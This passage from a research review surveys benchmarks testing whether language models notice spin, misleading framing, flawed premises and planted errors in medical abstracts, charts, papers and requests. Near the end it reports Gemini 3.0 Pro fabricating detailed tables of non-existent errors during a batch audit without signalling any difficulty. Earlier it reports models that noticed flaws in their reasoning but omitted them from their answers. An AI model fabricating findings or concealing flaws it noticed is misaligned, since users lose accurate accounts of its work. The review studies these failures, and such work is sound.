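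Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best F1 score for claims, 0.59, and GPT-4 Turbo had the best for evidence, 0.47. At its best, GPT-4 Turbo found 69% of the evidence the students had marked, but only about a third of the passages it returned were among those marked. These scores look less poor next to human agreement, which was also imperfect because several passages can reasonably count as support for one claim. When different annotators repeated the work on 30 papers, their F1 agreement with the original annotations was 0.76 for claims and 0.66 for evidence.

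Models found more of the evidence when asked about one claim at a time, but they also made more wrong links and took much longer to run. This matters for summaries because a model that writes one in a single pass does not go back through the paper for each claim. When working in a single pass, models got worse at finding relevant passages as papers grew longer.

The researchers also asked the models whether the evidence justified each claim, but they published scores only for finding the passages. A model could therefore get full marks by linking an overstated claim to the weak result behind it, without noticing the overstatement. The instructions also excluded claims made in the abstract, where audits of medical papers have found much of the spin. Other datasets do test whether a model can judge the support for a claim, including RIGOURATE, which rates how far claims in papers overstate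 their evidence, and FLAWS, which contains papers with planted errors.

Medical trials allow a more specific check for what is called outcome switching, where researchers report a different primary outcome, or main measure, from the one they named in advance. To catch it, a model has to recognize whether two descriptions refer to the same outcome. Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster (2026), in *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models*, tested this on 2,496 pairs of outcomes from published trial articles. One annotator had labeled each pair as matching or different.

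Judging some pairs requires medical knowledge. "Log HbA1c", a blood measurement used in diabetes, matches "glycaemic control", a broader term for keeping blood sugar in range. "Blood pressure" and "systolic BP" count as different because the second is only part of the first. The best single model had an F1 score of 0.75, and a vote among three small open models scored 0.78, compared with 0.67 for the best simple measure of text similarity. Older language models trained specifically on such pairs had scored 0.87 to 0.90, but on a version of the data that contained duplicates.

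The vote labeled 90% of pairs correctly, but always answering "different" would have scored 79%, because almost four in five pairs were different. The published precision and recall imply that the vote accepted about 7% of the different pairs as matches and rejected about 21% of the true matches. A checker built on this vote would often flag a switched outcome when the authors had only reworded it.

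The researchers also instructed the models to reject outcomes that were only partly reported. This helped two of the four models, but the Llama model began rejecting nearly everything, and the share of true matches it recognized fell from 58% to 33%.

Matching outcomes perfectly would still be only one part of detecting a switch. Most pairs of different outcomes in the data do not indicate a switch, because a trial reports many outcomes besides its primary one. A switch occurs only when none of the prominently reported outcomes matches the primary outcome. Both descriptions in each pair also come from journal articles, not from the public registries where researchers record their plans in advance, so the dataset cannot reveal when an article presents a new outcome as the original one.

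### What a message leads readers to believe

*RCMN*, from August 2026, focuses on what a claim makes people think rather than whether it is true. Each of its 2,216 messages, mostly from politicians and social media, is paired with the conclusion a reader would probably draw and the conclusion the evidence warrants. The more the two differ, the more misleading the message is.

One example is a post with accurate figures showing that American poverty fell under Donald Trump and rose under Joe Biden. A typical reader would conclude that the two presidents' policies caused the changes. The evidence supports a much weaker conclusion, because the pandemic, temporary relief payments and the choice of poverty measure all affected the figures. This gap between what a reader would conclude and what the evidence supports is similar to the gap between a source's framing and its evidence, except that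 here the evidence comes from a fact-checker's article and not from the post itself.

The dataset sorts the ways of misleading into six mechanisms. The table shows how common each mechanism is among the 2,052 messages that have one, and the F1 score of Claude Fable 5, the best model overall at identifying them.

| Mechanism | What the message does | Share | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported inference | Encourages a conclusion that goes beyond the evidence | 24.8% | 0.58 |
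| Exaggeration | Overstates size, frequency, certainty or severity | 22.8% | 0.65 |
| Omission | Leaves out context or selects favorable evidence | 17.6% | 0.46 |
| Fabrication | Invents or alters content | 16.1% | 0.63 |
| Miscontextualisation | Puts genuine content in the wrong time, place or setting | 11.2% | 0.51 |
| Misattribution | Credits words or actions to the wrong source | 7.5% | 0.41 |

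The first three mechanisms, which make up about 65% of cases, are also the usual ways a source's framing goes beyond its own evidence. Detecting the other three generally requires outside information, since even a careful reader can't tell from a message alone that someone invented a quotation.

All five models tested were good at predicting what readers would take away: between 84% and 97% of their answers fully matched the reference interpretation. They were much worse at identifying how the message misled. Claude Fable 5 scored an average of 0.52 across the six mechanisms and a "not misleading" category, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.38, and the other three scored between 0.17 and 0.33.

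The gap comes partly from the test itself. The test gave the models the message and a description of its context, but not the evidence against the message, so they sometimes had to guess what was missing. The benchmark also does not score the interpretation that the evidence warrants, so a model never has to show that it can identify what the evidence supports, which is the part of the contrast that matters most for detecting a mismatch.

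GPT-5.6 Sol's results also call for caution because it extracted the evidence for the dataset, and a model drafted the first labels, which people then checked. GPT-5.6 Sol led by a wide margin in judging a message's intent, with an F1 of 0.97 for persuasive messages, while no other model exceeded 0.62. It may have scored higher because it was matching its own earlier work.

Only 63 of the messages are not misleading, and the models were poor at recognizing them. Claude Fable 5 scored 0.39 on this category and the other four at most 0.18. With so few of these messages, a modest number of false alarms or misses changes the score a lot, so the result is weak evidence of contrarian bias. It does show that a dataset drawn from fact-checkers' files cannot measure false alarms well. MM-Misleading, which compares what a news preview suggests with what the full article supports, is closer to a single-source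 test.

### Marking doubts in a news article

None of these datasets records what a skilled reader notices while reading a whole article. The Max Planck Institute for Software Systems (MPI-SWS), a German research institute, has designed an annotation task that would. Its *Guidelines* tell annotators to read the entire article first, then mark two well-supported passages and every passage that calls for critical thought.

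For each doubtful passage, the annotator writes what a careless reader would conclude and a question that a careful reader should ask. The annotator then rates the problem from 1 to 5, where 1 means they still believe the careless reader's conclusion and 5 means they don't believe it at all. An issue can also apply to a whole article, as in an example where an article about AI agents keeps promoting one company's product.

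One worked example is an article about the arrest of the influencer Andrew Tate in Romania. It describes a video in which Tate handled pizza boxes with Romanian writing, "potentially letting officials know" where he was. A careless reader would conclude that the video led to the arrest. The suggested question, with a severity of 3, is what evidence the article gives that the authorities didn't already know where he was. This is a mismatch in the strict sense because the article itself lacks evidence for the story it suggests.

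Other examples are broader, such as the question of whether the roughly 7,000 "superbug" infections in a report are a lot. That is a good question, but a missing comparison does not make the report's framing wrong. A model that learned to treat every such question as a warning would raise doubts about most news articles. The severity ratings help because a developer could train a model to mention only problems rated 4 or 5.

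The annotators' standards would also need checking. In the guide's example of a well-supported passage, people who drank coffee in the morning had a lower risk of dying from heart disease, and the approved takeaway is that morning coffee "may be better for heart health". This moves from correlation toward cause, and Sumner and colleagues' coders would have counted it as a stronger claim than the finding.

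MPI-SWS has apparently not yet published a dataset or a paper based on the guide. The nearest published equivalents are small or have a different aim. *BAIT* (2026) takes 50 English news articles and marks passages that could trigger readers' cognitive biases. It compares where six models place such marks with the surface cues of each bias, and proposes further training to test whether models can look past those cues. *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems* (2026) describes a task in which a system reads a news article and writes ten questions that a thoughtful reader should investigate, ranked by importance. A second task is to write a 250-word report on what readers should know to judge the article's trustworthiness. Both resources resemble MPI-SWS's "question to ask", but in both, the system is instructed in advance to be critical.

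The table below compares the main datasets. "Sound cases" are claims or documents whose evidence supports them. A test needs these cases to count false alarms.

| Dataset | What it compares | Who labeled it | Sound cases | Unprompted detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | Written claim and Wikipedia | Annotators | Yes | No |
| SciFact | Expert-written claim and abstracts | Experts | Yes | No |
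| AVeriTeC | Real claim and web pages | Hired annotators | Yes, about a quarter | No |
| Yoon and colleagues' corpus | Headline and altered article | Automatic | Yes, but unchecked | No |
| Missci and MissciPlus | False claim and the study it cites | Master's students, from fact-checks | No | No |
| CLAIM-BENCH | Claim and evidence in one paper | PhD students | Not rated | No |
| Trial outcome pairs | Primary and reported outcome | One annotator | Yes, matching pairs | No |
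| *RCMN* | Likely and warranted interpretation | AI model, then human checks | 63 of 2,216 | No |
| MPI-SWS guide | Careless and careful reading of an article | Annotators | Two sound passages per article | No |

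## Controlled experiments on whether models adopt a misleading presentation

To test whether a slanted text changes what a model concludes when nobody has singled out a claim for it to check, researchers use matched pairs, which are two versions of a source that differ, as far as possible, only in whether the framing fits the evidence. If a model draws a rosier conclusion from the slanted version, the framing has probably influenced it. Fact-checking datasets can't show this because they only test whether a model can judge a claim that someone has already picked out.

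### Spin in cancer abstracts

Yun and colleagues ran the fullest experiment of this kind, reusing the 30 pairs of abstracts from Boutron's trial with clinicians. They tested 22 models, all from 2024 or earlier: seven commercial models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, eight general-purpose open models, and seven open models with extra medical training.

The first task was prompted detection. The prompt explained what spin is, gave emphasis on a secondary outcome as an example, and asked for a yes or a no. Half of the 60 abstracts contained spin, so guessing would give an accuracy of about 0.50. The models averaged 0.67. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best with 0.97, or 58 of the 60 abstracts, followed by GPT-4o Mini with 0.85. A few models scored close to 0.50 because they gave the same answer every time. Medical training made no visible difference, with an average of 0.63 for the medical models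 and 0.64 for the general open ones. (A later passage of the paper puts the overall mean at 0.76, but this seems to be a slip, since the averages for the three groups of models combine to 0.67.)

In the second task, the prompt didn't mention spin. The models answered the same questions as the clinicians, on the same scale from 0 to 10. On average, they rated the treatment's benefit 3.38 points higher after reading the version with spin, compared with 0.71 points for the clinicians. All 22 models shifted more than the clinicians did, including the six that had detected spin with an accuracy above 0.80.

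In the third task, models explained each abstract in language a fifth grader could understand. Three of the models then rated the treatments from these summaries alone. When the summary came from an abstract with spin, ratings were 2.47 points higher from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.59 points higher from GPT-4o Mini and 4.32 points higher from OpenBioLLM 70B, a medical model. These gaps are about as large as when the models read the abstracts themselves, so simplifying the text removed little of the spin. The size of the gap depended more on which model rated the treatments than on which one wrote the summary. No people rated the summaries, and they might react less strongly than these models, as the clinicians did to the abstracts.

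### What the gap in ratings measures

The models appeared almost five times as easy to mislead as the clinicians, but, as in the clinicians' trial, the gap between ratings of the two versions may partly reflect changes in content. In the trial of a technique for use with colposcopy, the version with spin reports the rise in detection among women with mildly abnormal earlier results. The neutral version replaces this with the nonsignificant result for all women and concludes that the technique was no better for women with mildly abnormal results, the group in which the original had reported an increase. GPT-4o Mini rated the benefit 7 for the first version and 3 for the second. A careful reader who saw only one version would also have some reason to rate the benefit higher after reading the first.

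The clinicians read the same altered texts, so the changes in content can't by themselves explain why the models shifted so much further. Part of the difference could arise if clinicians tend to stay near the middle of a ten-point scale and models don't. A cleaner experiment would keep every reported result and change only the conclusion and the emphasis.

A small gap doesn't prove good judgment either, because a model that rated every treatment 2 out of 10 would have a gap of zero. All 30 trials had null results, so the set includes no clearly effective treatment for which such a low rating would be an obvious mistake.

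This weakness makes it hard to tell how well the researchers' remedies worked. They tried three additions to the prompt. One told the model whether the abstract actually contained spin, and another gave it its own answer from the detection task. The third asked the model to decide whether there was spin and then rate the benefit in the same response. The table shows how much higher the benefit ratings were for the versions with spin. Its last column covers a second, larger set of abstracts.

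| Prompt | 30 cancer pairs | 150 other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of spin | 3.38 | 1.99 |
| States the model's own earlier verdict | 2.59 | 2.00 |
| States the true answer | 1.94 | 1.05 |
| Asks for a verdict, then a rating | 1.14 | Some reduction, but less than with the true answer |

All three additions also defined spin and told the model to be more skeptical of abstracts that contain it. On the cancer pairs, asking the model for a verdict worked better than supplying the true answer. This is odd if the benefit comes from knowing which abstracts are slanted, because the models' verdicts were often wrong and the supplied answers never were. Perhaps a model is more likely to act on a verdict it has just written. But the question may also have made the models harsher toward every abstract, which would shrink the gap without improving their judgment. In the colposcopy example, GPT-4o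 Mini lowered its rating of the neutral version from 3 to 2 under all three additions, even when the prompt stated that the text contained no spin. One example can't show whether this happened generally, but the average ratings for neutral abstracts would.

The second set starts from 150 abstracts in orthopedics, emergency medicine and obesity research that earlier audits had marked as containing spin. GPT-4o wrote the neutral versions, following the instructions that Boutron's team had used. Average detection accuracy fell to 0.60, and the gap in benefit ratings fell to 1.99 points. Both declines may be partly artificial, because some spin may have survived in the supposedly neutral versions. The researchers corrected the formatting of GPT-4o's rewrites but not their substance.

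On these abstracts, reminding a model of its own verdict did not improve its benefit ratings, which is unsurprising because the verdict was wrong 40% of the time. This case is more realistic for a product that adds such a warning, because nobody supplies the true answer in ordinary use.

It is unclear whether current models would show the same gap. The 2026 study by Ajdovec and colleagues doesn't answer this, since it tested only small, older open models, and only on matching trial outcomes. Its results do suggest that a model's explanations for a reported mismatch may be unreliable. The researchers judged just over half of their models' explanations valuable, and about one in ten contained invented details.

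### Charts that distort the same data

Misleading charts allow a cleaner comparison than abstracts because researchers can plot the same numbers twice, once misleadingly and once plainly. In *The Perils of Chart Deception*, Mahbub, Islam and colleagues (2025) made 800 such pairs from real data tables, using eight misleading designs. One starts the vertical axis above zero, which exaggerates the differences between bars. Another turns the axis upside down, so that a rise looks like a fall. Ten models answered a multiple-choice question about each chart on a seven-point scale, and the prompt contained no hint that the chart might be misleading.

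Upside-down axes significantly changed the answers of all ten models. Stretching or flattening the chart affected nine, and cutting off the bottom of the axis affected seven. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most resistant, and its answers pointed out the inversion in 79 of the 100 upside-down charts. None of the open models' answers did.

A changed answer isn't necessarily a worse one, since a model may also misread an honest chart. In a follow-up from July 2026, Mahbub, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Chart Deception in Vision–Language Models*, therefore measured how much error the misleading design adds. If *G* is the correct option on the seven-point scale, *O* the model's answer for the honest chart and *M* its answer for the misleading one, the score for a pair is

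|*M* − *G*| − |*O* − *G*|.

If the correct option is 3 and a model answers 4 for the honest chart and 6 for the misleading one, its error grows from one step to three, so the score is 2. The average score over all pairs ranged from 0.10 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.64 for Qwen3-VL 8B, an open model from Alibaba, with GPT-4o at 0.50. Upside-down axes increased the error by far the most. They moved the answers of eight of the ten models between 1.97 and 2.61 steps further from the correct one, but those of Gemini 2.5 Pro only 0.18. The wording of the question may explain some of this, because it asked for the overall trend of "the line", which does slope downward on an upside-down chart of rising values.

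Larger models weren't reliably better. The smallest Qwen model, with 2 billion parameters, scored 0.25, which is better than the 32-billion model's 0.62. But on charts with a cut-off axis the small model scored exactly zero, apparently because it gave the same answers for both versions of a chart, whether or not they were right. A low score, like a small gap in benefit ratings, can therefore mean either that a model sees through a distortion or that it barely responds to the chart.

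Mahbub and colleagues also tested a remedy that doesn't tell the model to look for deception. The model first converts the chart into a structured description of its data values, axes and scales, then answers the question using both the chart and the description. Eight of the ten models improved, with GPT-4o's score falling from 0.50 to 0.26 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.10 to 0.02. However, the description format includes an optional field for visual warnings, which gives the model some hint.

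For Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller and cheaper model, the remedy made results slightly worse. Sometimes its description contained wrong values. Other times the description correctly recorded that the axis was upside down, but the model still answered as though the line were falling. A similar remedy for text, having a model write down a paper's main results before it summarizes the conclusion, would face the same two risks.

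### Exaggerated sentences in a paper under review

Adding unsupported praise to a paper also changes its framing without changing its evidence. In *Can Large Language Models Be Trusted Paper Reviewers?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a system in which GPT-4o reviews conference submissions. They had a language model write sentences that exaggerated one paper's contribution without citing any data, then inserted them into its abstract and conclusion. The system reviewed the original and edited versions five times each, and the average score rose from 85.8 to 88.4 out of 100.

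This is weak evidence. The original paper received scores of 85, 85, 87, 87 and 85, and the exaggerated version received 85, 92, 92, 85 and 88. A standard *t*-test on these ten numbers gives a P value of about 0.18, so a difference this large could easily arise by chance. Even if the effect is real for this paper, it may not hold for others.

Another of the team's experiments suggests why such a system might miss a mismatch. The researchers asked it whether a paper had a strong research background and addressed an important question. Its answer was nearly the same whether it had the whole paper or only the title and abstract. With the title alone, it described a different paper. Li and colleagues report this comparison for only one question, but a reviewer that relies on the abstract can't detect when the results further down fail to support it. The system searched for passages related to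 each question, which may have favored the abstract, so a model that reads the full text in order might do better.

### Noticing a problem without mentioning it

A model that repeats a misleading claim may have noticed the problem. Training needs to teach such a model when to point the problem out. Researchers can sometimes tell whether a model noticed by asking it separately or by reading the reasoning that many newer models write before their final answer.

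Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025), in *The SMeL Test*, studied this with unreliable sources. They had GPT-4o write documents about fictional government agencies, crimes and disasters, in styles ranging from *Encyclopædia Britannica* to the anonymous forum 4chan, fan fiction and conspiratorial rants. Because the subjects don't exist, a model can't answer from memory. They gave each document a web address showing its supposed origin, and in every prompt they told the model being tested to disregard untrustworthy sources. The table gives error rates for the forum posts in three tasks.

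| Task | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | OpenAI o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a question when only the forum post contains an answer | 99.5% | 37.3% | 99.2% |
| Answer it when an encyclopedia entry gives a different figure | 10.3% | 2.7% | 1.3% |
| Write a summary from the entry and the post | 19.7% | 6.7% | 40.7% |

All the models could identify the more reliable sources when asked. o3 also acted on this when two sources conflicted, nearly always choosing the encyclopedia's figure. But two-fifths of its summaries included a claim found only in the forum post. Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning in another case shows how this can happen. It noted early on that a document was fan fiction and should be used with caution, but its summary still said the agency may run a "Climate Resilience Grant Program", which existed only in the story.

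The scoring inflates these error rates. A summary counted as wrong if it contained the unreliable source's claim, apparently even if it attributed the claim to that source. An answer that gave both conflicting figures also counted as wrong, as did "I don't know". One version of the test used 413 pairs of real news articles, with one article in each pair from Reuters and the other from an unreliable site. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an error rate of 24% on this version, but most of those errors were refusals to answer (22% of all responses), and it rarely chose the wrong source. When it was asked why it had declined, its explanation usually described the Reuters article as more trustworthy.

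Doubting a source because of where it comes from is also different from checking its conclusion against its own evidence. The breast cancer abstract appeared in a respected journal, so a model that judged texts only by their origin would accept its conclusion.

The mathematics problems in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* are closer to a mismatch because the contradiction is in the text itself. In one problem, a skein of yarn is 364 yards long, and Mariah is described as having used both a quarter of a skein and 182 yards, which is half a skein. The model DeepSeek-R1 repeatedly returned to this contradiction in its reasoning, but then ignored the quarter, calculated an answer from the 182 yards and never told the user that the problem was inconsistent.

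*RPCBench* measures how often this happens in requests for recommendations. In one request, the user attributes a book to Harvard University Press, but the catalog given to the model lists a different publisher. For seven models whose reasoning was available, *RPCBench* compares the reasoning with the final answer in 31,172 responses. When the reasoning identified the flaw, the answer left it out 26.9% of the time. The rate was 19.9% for GPT-5.5, the best of the seven.

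These omissions account for about half of the flaws that the models failed to mention. But omitting a flaw isn't always a mistake. The models were most likely to omit a flaw they had noticed when the request merely lacked some detail, and they omitted 73% of these. In one such request, a user wants a weight bench that can hold them and their plates but doesn't give the total weight. Recommending the only bench with a stated limit, 600 pounds, is a sensible answer.

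Longer reasoning doesn't solve the problem. When the researchers sorted each model's responses by length of reasoning, the answers mentioned up to 63% of the flaws in the middle of the range but only 39% in the longest tenth. This could be partly because harder cases need longer reasoning, but the overall quality of the models' criticism still declined after the researchers adjusted for the type of flaw, the model and the length of the request.

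### How much it helps to ask

*Don't Take the Premise for Granted* provides the most direct comparison of prompted and unprompted detection. Each of its 1,200 mathematics problems has a sound version, a flawed version, and a flawed version with an instruction to check the premises for errors. The table shows how often some of the 15 models pointed out the flaw.

| Model | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
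|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40.5% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 38.2% | 77.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.2% | 69.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 28.2% | 73.2% |
| GPT-4o | 11.0% | 57.4% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 4.0% | 74.2% |

With the instruction to look for flaws, the average across all 15 models rises from 26% to 66%, and every model improves by at least 26 points. Inability alone therefore can't explain the low rates without the instruction. For instance, o4-mini found about three-quarters of the flaws when told to look and mentioned almost none otherwise.

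But the researchers used the sound versions only to compare the length of the answers and did not count false alarms. The instruction may have made models better at telling flawed problems from sound ones, or just more likely to object to any problem. The second possibility is serious, because in Glockner's experiment on fallacies, models asked to name the fallacies in a claim found them in most true claims too.

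Difficulty also matters. Models most often caught a premise that plainly contradicted another, and least often caught an error inside a partly worked solution that they had to continue. Without the instruction, DeepSeek-V3 caught about 48% of the flaws in the easiest problems and 29% in the hardest. Spin in a trial report is probably one of the harder flaws to catch, because a reader has to work out what a confidence interval implies before the conclusion looks wrong.

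*RPCBench* has the opposite gap. It includes sound requests, to which the models almost never objected, but its prompts never tell the models to check. On the full set of 4,623 flawed requests, the newer models tested pointed out 51.5% of the flaws on average, and the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, pointed out 60.0%. The newer models pointed out only 10% of the flaws in requests that lacked a detail. Without those requests, their average would be about 68%.

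That is a better guide to how current models handle a clear conflict between a request and the evidence in front of them. The very low false-alarm rate is less likely to carry over to other tasks, because the researchers wrote each sound request to have one clearly correct answer, and few real articles or abstracts are that clear-cut.

Irrelevant material seems to make flaws harder to catch. When the researchers stripped 400 requests of information unrelated to the flaw, a combined score for detecting, explaining and handling flaws rose from 0.53 to 0.67. A long report surrounds its key result with far more text than these requests do, so a model may miss more flaws when summarizing one.

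The experiments agree that models often adopt a misleading presentation or fail to object to a flaw when nobody has warned them, whether the material is an abstract, a chart, a mathematics problem or a request for a recommendation. There is much less evidence that they do better when asked. Only the experiments with mathematics problems measured how often models caught the same flaws with and without being asked, and they didn't count false alarms. Yun and colleagues come close. They showed that a model can separate slanted abstracts from neutral ones on request, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet classifying 58 of 60 correctly. But their other tasks measured how far spin moved a model's rating, not whether the model mentioned it, so they can't show how often the same model would have warned a reader unprompted.

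Asking therefore very likely makes models report more real flaws, but it is still unknown how much of the gain comes from better judgment. To find out, researchers could request summaries of both versions in each matched pair, with and without an instruction to check the conclusion, and count the warnings in each of the four conditions.

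## Experiments with errors planted in documents

Writing matched pairs by hand is slow, and Boutron's team produced only 30. Researchers can build larger tests by planting errors in published documents and asking a model to find them. They know what each error is and where they put it, so nobody has to work out afterwards what is wrong with the document. A language model can do most of the planting.

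These tests are less realistic because a planted error may be cruder than an author's own spin. An author who wants a weak result to look strong can shape the whole text around it, whereas a planted error often clashes with the original text. Most of the tests also tell the model to look for errors, so they measure only whether it finds them when prompted.

### Errors that undermine a paper's claims

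Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FLAWS*, used Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 to plant errors in papers from ICML 2025, a leading machine learning conference. The model first listed a paper's main claims, then, for each claim, rewrote one or more passages so that the claim no longer held. The error had to be a conceptual flaw, fit the surrounding text and be detectable from the paper alone. An altered paper would normally still make the claim, but its method or evidence would no longer support it, so the result is similar to a mismatch.

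Xi and colleagues then removed the easy errors. A fresh copy of the model that planted the errors filtered out those it classified as too obvious. Another copy was told that the altered paper contained a broken claim and searched for it, and the researchers discarded any error it found. Only 39% of Gemini's errors and 7% of GPT-5's remained. The finished benchmark has 713 altered papers with one planted error each. People checked 118 of the planted errors and judged 110 valid.

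Each model under test read the paper as a PDF and returned up to ten excerpts that might contain an error, with the most serious first. The answer key lists every passage that the error affects, including passages the planting model did not change. An excerpt counts as correct if a judge model accepts it, or if its similarity to a passage in the key is above 0.5. The similarity is

1 − *d* / *n*,

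where *d* is the smallest number of word insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other, and *n* is the number of words in the longer text. If both texts have 20 words and differ by eight substitutions, the similarity is 0.6 and the excerpt counts. This scoring agreed with human judgment in 246 of 253 cases. It checks only the location, so a model can get credit for quoting the right passage for the wrong reason.

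| Model | Found in first excerpt | In first three | In first ten | Typical number of excerpts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9.0% | 19.2% | 39.1% | 9 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 5.9% | 16.3% | 35.2% | 9 |
| Grok 4 | 8.8% | 16.3% | 23.4% | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 12.6% | 21.5% | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.6% | 15.7% | 19.8% | 4 |

Much of GPT-5's lead comes from listing more excerpts. The models' scores are much closer when only the first three excerpts count. The benchmark doesn't penalize wrong excerpts and includes no unaltered papers, so it can't show whether a model that lists nine excerpts is better at finding errors than one that lists four or just guesses more.

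The scores are also low by design, because the filters kept only errors that a strong model had missed. GPT-5 first threw out most of its own errors as too obvious, then found about half of the rest in the search step. The 39.1% is therefore a poor measure of how often models catch errors in general.

### Newer models and the wording of the request

Newer models do better on similar tests. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, planted errors in papers from eight fields. GPT-5.5 found 59.8% of them with a single prompt and 71.6% as part of OpenAIReview, an open-source system that checks one passage at a time while keeping a running summary of the paper. With this system, it found 85.2% of errors in experimental design or analysis, such as reversed causality and misinterpreted results, but only 47.3% of small changes to equations and numbers.

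The first of these categories is the closest to a mismatch, so the result is encouraging. But a language model wrote the errors, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that other language models may easily notice such errors.

Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers for *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* The models found nearly all of the first set, so Litvak made harder ones, partly by deleting text. GPT-5.5 then found 71 of the 100, and all the systems together found 93. The seven that every system missed were all deletions. In one case, Litvak had removed a paper's statement that it reported all its measures and exclusions, and no system raised the possibility of unreported ones. A model that reads only the source is therefore likely to be weakest where an author has left out an unfavorable result.

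The wording of the request can matter as much as the choice of model. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning. They gave each model either a one-sentence request for a referee report or 978 lines of instructions on what to check in a review.

| Model | Astrophysics: one sentence | Astrophysics: instructions | Machine learning: one sentence | Machine learning: instructions |
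|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 61.3% | 63.9% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 53.3% | 43.9% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 37.3% | 11.1% | 51.1% |

A request for a referee report invites criticism but doesn't say what to look for, so it falls between prompted and unprompted detection. Gemini 3.1 Pro found three to five times as many errors with the instructions, so without them it missed many errors it was able to find. GPT-5.5 depended less on the instructions. A request for a summary doesn't invite criticism at all, so detection rates would probably be lower than those in the one-sentence columns.

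*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) shows the same pattern in two older open models. Pixtral-Large's detection rate was between 14% and 18% when it was prompted for an ordinary review and 25% when it was prompted for verification. With the ordinary prompt, neither model detected any of the sentences that reversed a trend in the results, which are the planted errors most like a headline that contradicts its article.

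### Right answers that rest on the wrong sentences

In a simpler test, the model only answers whether a document contradicts itself. But a model can correctly answer "yes" and then point to a harmless sentence. This would count as a success in an accuracy score, but a user who checked the sentence would find nothing wrong and might dismiss the warning. Some models also answer "yes" for almost every document. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026), Google's Gemma 3 27B reported "clear errors" in nearly every published article it was given.

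Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs*, therefore score the sentences that a model cites. They use ContraDoc, a collection of 449 documents with one inconsistent sentence each and 442 consistent documents, and a variant with two inconsistent sentences per document. If *E* is the set of sentences in the answer key and *C* the set that the model cites, the three scores for a document are:

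- evidence hit: 1 if *C* contains all of *E*, otherwise 0
- evidence precision: the share of *C* that is in *E*
- evidence recall: the share of *E* that is in *C*

Suppose the key has two sentences and the model cites four, one of them correct. The hit score is 0, precision is 0.25 and recall is 0.5. A model that cited the entire document would have perfect hit and recall scores, but its precision would be close to zero.

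A model that answers "no" on an inconsistent document scores zero on all three measures for that document. The overall hit rate is therefore the share of inconsistent documents that the model recognizes, multiplied by its hit rate on those. A model that recognizes 80% of them and cites the right sentences in 60% of those cases has an overall hit rate of 48%. The evidence scores leave out consistent documents, so false alarms on those must be counted separately.

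Tan and colleagues also propose a way to find more of the evidence. The model cites the sentences it considers inconsistent, a program deletes them, and the model reads the document again. This repeats until the model finds nothing more, and a final step removes weak candidates. Overall, the method extracted evidence better than three other prompting methods with both GPT-4o and an open Llama model, but it was not clearly better at answering yes or no. The final step must keep at least one sentence, so it can't withdraw a mistaken "yes".

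When a source's conclusion doesn't match its evidence, the answer key needs to include both the misleading conclusion and the result that undercuts it. ContraDoc marks only the inconsistent sentence, so a model can get full marks without identifying what that sentence conflicts with. For the breast cancer abstract, a useful answer would cite both "at least as effective" and the confidence interval.

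### How well people find planted errors

Researchers used planted errors to test people before they used them to test language models. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* describes an experiment in which a medical journal asked 607 peer reviewers to examine trial reports with nine major errors added. The reviewers found an average of 2.6 of the nine. They were writing ordinary reviews, so their result is a fairer comparison for a model asked to write a referee report than for one told to look for errors.

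Gokul, Tenneti and Nakkiran (2025), in *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems*, gave two expert annotators 140 examples of contradictions written by a language model. The annotators recognized 84 of the 100 in which one document contradicted itself or two documents contradicted each other, but only 17 of the 40 that depended on combining three documents. In one example of this type, a family always vacations in the tropics in winter, skis every winter, and takes only one vacation a year. Spin can have a similar structure, as when "at least as effective" looks compatible with a nonsignificant difference until the reader remembers that the claim also requires a noninferiority margin.

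The score of 17 out of 40 may understate how well people detect contradictions. The researchers confirmed that the 16 simpler examples the annotators had missed were real contradictions, but they report no such check for the other 23. One printed example has two identical descriptions of a painter and a third text about someone with the same name who devotes all his time to his work, which is hardly a contradiction. Every example was supposed to contain a contradiction, so the study can't measure how often people report contradictions that aren't there.

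### Auditing documents in batches

*When Auditors Fabricate* (Parekh, Pendyala Ravinder and colleagues, 2026) tested how well Gemini 3.0 Pro could check many documents at once. The test used 60 academic papers, each with three planted errors: a typo, a reversed claim and an absurd phrase. In one paper, for example, "improvements" became "deteriorations", and in many papers "supply chain" became "dolphin choir".

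| Documents | How the model received them | Errors found |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | One at a time | 3 of 6 (50%) |
| 10 | A batch of 7 and a batch of 3 | 18 of 30 (60%) |
| 48 | Six batches of 8 | 4 of 144 (2.8%) |

Given the 48 documents, the model returned complete tables of errors that did not exist, with page numbers and supposed original wording, and did not report that it was having trouble. The tables included a "telepathic squirrel" and a "quantum-powered toaster", which resemble the planted absurdities but appear in none of the papers.

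Parekh and colleagues conclude that error detection was adequate with 1 to 10 documents and collapsed with 48. But the model received the 48 documents eight at a time, and one extra document per batch can hardly explain the drop, since the model had found 15 of 21 errors in the earlier batch of seven. If the six batches shared a conversation, accumulated material from earlier batches may have interfered with later ones.

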